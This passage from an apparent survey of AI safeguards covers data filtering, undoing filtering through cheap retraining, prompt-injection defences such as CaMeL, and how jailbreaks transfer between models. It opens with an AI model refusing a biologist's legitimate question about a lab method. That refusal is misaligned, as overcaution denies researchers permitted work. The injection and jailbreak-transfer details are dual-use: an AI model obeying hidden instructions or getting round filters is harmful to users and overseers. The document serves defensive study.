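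Broad safeguards can also hinder people doing medical research. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a molecular biologist asked several models about a laboratory method for detecting microbes in patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused, while every other model answered. The biologist rated the answers from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, highest. This was a single question marked by one person, but it shows how a broad safeguard can send honest users to models that their developers can't monitor or patch.

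### Removing the dangerous ability

If a model never learned how to do something, no jailbreak can make it do that. In principle this is the broadest defence, because it works however the attacker words the request. Developers try to achieve it by filtering the training data.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained new models from scratch. The models kept their useful abilities and lost 33% of their advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, so most of the measured harmful ability remained. On a test where guessing scores 25%, for example, a loss of that size would reduce a score of 55% to 45%.

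The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
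| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The improvement probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase and which finding software flaws relies on heavily. Removing facts about a narrow subject may work better than removing examples of a skill that other training also teaches. The cuts did achieve Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do, since an attacker could already get a slightly higher-scoring model from DeepSeek.

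The UK institute's October 2026 study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues), looked at whether filtering lasts once users have the model. The researchers worked with models that learn patterns in proteins, as language models do in text. They trained versions of several sizes on data with and without proteins from viruses, then compared them on tasks such as predicting how a mutation affects a protein.

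Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and this effect grew with model size. On the mutation task, scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. On another task, about three-quarters of the performance loss came from a single family of viruses, so the filter's protection was less broad than the average suggests.

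Further training on the removed kinds of protein brought even the largest filtered model back to the unfiltered level on the two main tasks, for about $80 of computing. Larger models cost more to restore, and the largest in the study had only 3 billion parameters. Anyone attempting this would also need suitable data and some skill in training models, which the $80 doesn't include.

Filtering is still harder to undo than most alternatives. Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which reversing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than reversing safety training. But AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers sometimes use filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. An $80 repair makes that justification weak for models like these. Filtering may be more useful in a model that stays on the developer's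 servers, where users can't freely retrain it, though such a model might find some of the missing material if it can search the web.

Filtering also takes the ability away from legitimate researchers. In a related technique, developers train a model so that dangerous knowledge ends up in a small, known group of parameters, then delete that group before release. They can keep the complete version for trusted users and offer the reduced one to everyone else.

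### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Prompt injection allows another kind of broad defence, because the attacker usually wants an agent to take an action, such as sending someone's private files. A developer can design the agent so that hidden instructions can't trigger such an action even if they fool the model. This defence doesn't have to recognise any particular attack, and it weakens Premise 4 of the arms-race argument by making escape less useful.

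*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper argues that even better detection will remain unreliable for agents that can do anything, and recommends deliberately limiting what agents can do.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second extracts information, such as a date or an address, from emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules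 before every action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document and email the summary to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the document to send the user's passwords to a stranger can't add that step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the document. The hidden text could still make the summary wrong. If the program had to find the colleague's address in an untrusted email, an attacker might change the address too, but a rule could stop the agent from sending private information to an address found that way.

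CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest drop for a defence that should work against injections nobody has seen. By contrast, the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks mostly tried to make a model resist malicious text or to detect it.

The guarantees depend on the rules and on the software that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Users or companies also have to set rules for which actions to allow. These rules must be strict enough to keep private information from leaking, but not so strict that the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission.

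This approach is also less useful for open-ended work. An agent researching an unfamiliar problem often has to read something before it can decide what to do next, and CaMeL gets much of its security from making the plan first. The approach doesn't help against ordinary jailbreaks either, because in those the attacker is the user giving the instructions.

### Do different systems fail on different attacks?

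If many companies build their models in the same way, one jailbreak might work on all of them, much as one disease can destroy a whole harvest when farmers plant a single variety of crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on the farming comparison alone, and conclude that using one algorithm everywhere does less harm than critics suppose. But their argument is about decisions such as hiring and lending, where the main concern is unfairness or error. Shared weaknesses are a bigger problem when attackers are looking for them, as they are with jailbreaks.

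In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small language models the same kind of safety training and tested each on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They then measured how closely the successful prompts matched between each pair of models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| What the two models share | Agreement on which jailbreaks work |
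|---|---|
| The same original model, with safety examples in a different order | 0.98 |
| The same training data, but separate original training runs | 0.81 |
| Neither the training data nor the original training run | 0.78 |

Retraining a model from scratch changes its weaknesses, even with the same data. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was the most successful against two models 67% of the time when they shared an original training run, but 27% of the time when they did not. A company that tests only one trained model may therefore be misled about which attack to fix first.

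Even so, an attacker could reuse most of what worked. Chang and colleagues took the most successful 10% of prompts against one model and tried them on another from a separate training run. The prompts succeeded only about 7% less often, and using different training data made little further difference. Retraining alone therefore adds little diversity. Leading models may have less in common, because the models tested had at most 1 billion parameters and different companies' models differ in more than their training runs.

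AI models may become more alike, because developers often train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a process called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the effect. They find the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, then divide it by the number of models in the group. If it takes two attacks to break eight out of ten models, the score at 80% is 0.2. A low score means that the models share weaknesses.

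In experiments with classifiers of handwritten digits, groups with more varied designs and training scored higher. When the researchers trained 20 varied classifiers on labels from one "teacher" model, far fewer attacks were enough to break most of the group. Each classifier was still about as hard to break on its own as before, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude Opus model also scored lower than the groups of models they were built from. The scores are estimates because the method can't check every possible attack.

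Diversity among systems limits an attacker who wants to hijack many people's agents at once, but it can help one who needs only a single model to answer a dangerous question. Suppose ten companies run different systems, and a new technique has an independent 10% chance of working on each. The chance that it works on at least one is about 65%. If all ten companies ran the same system, that chance would fall to 10%, but a technique that worked on one would work on all of them.
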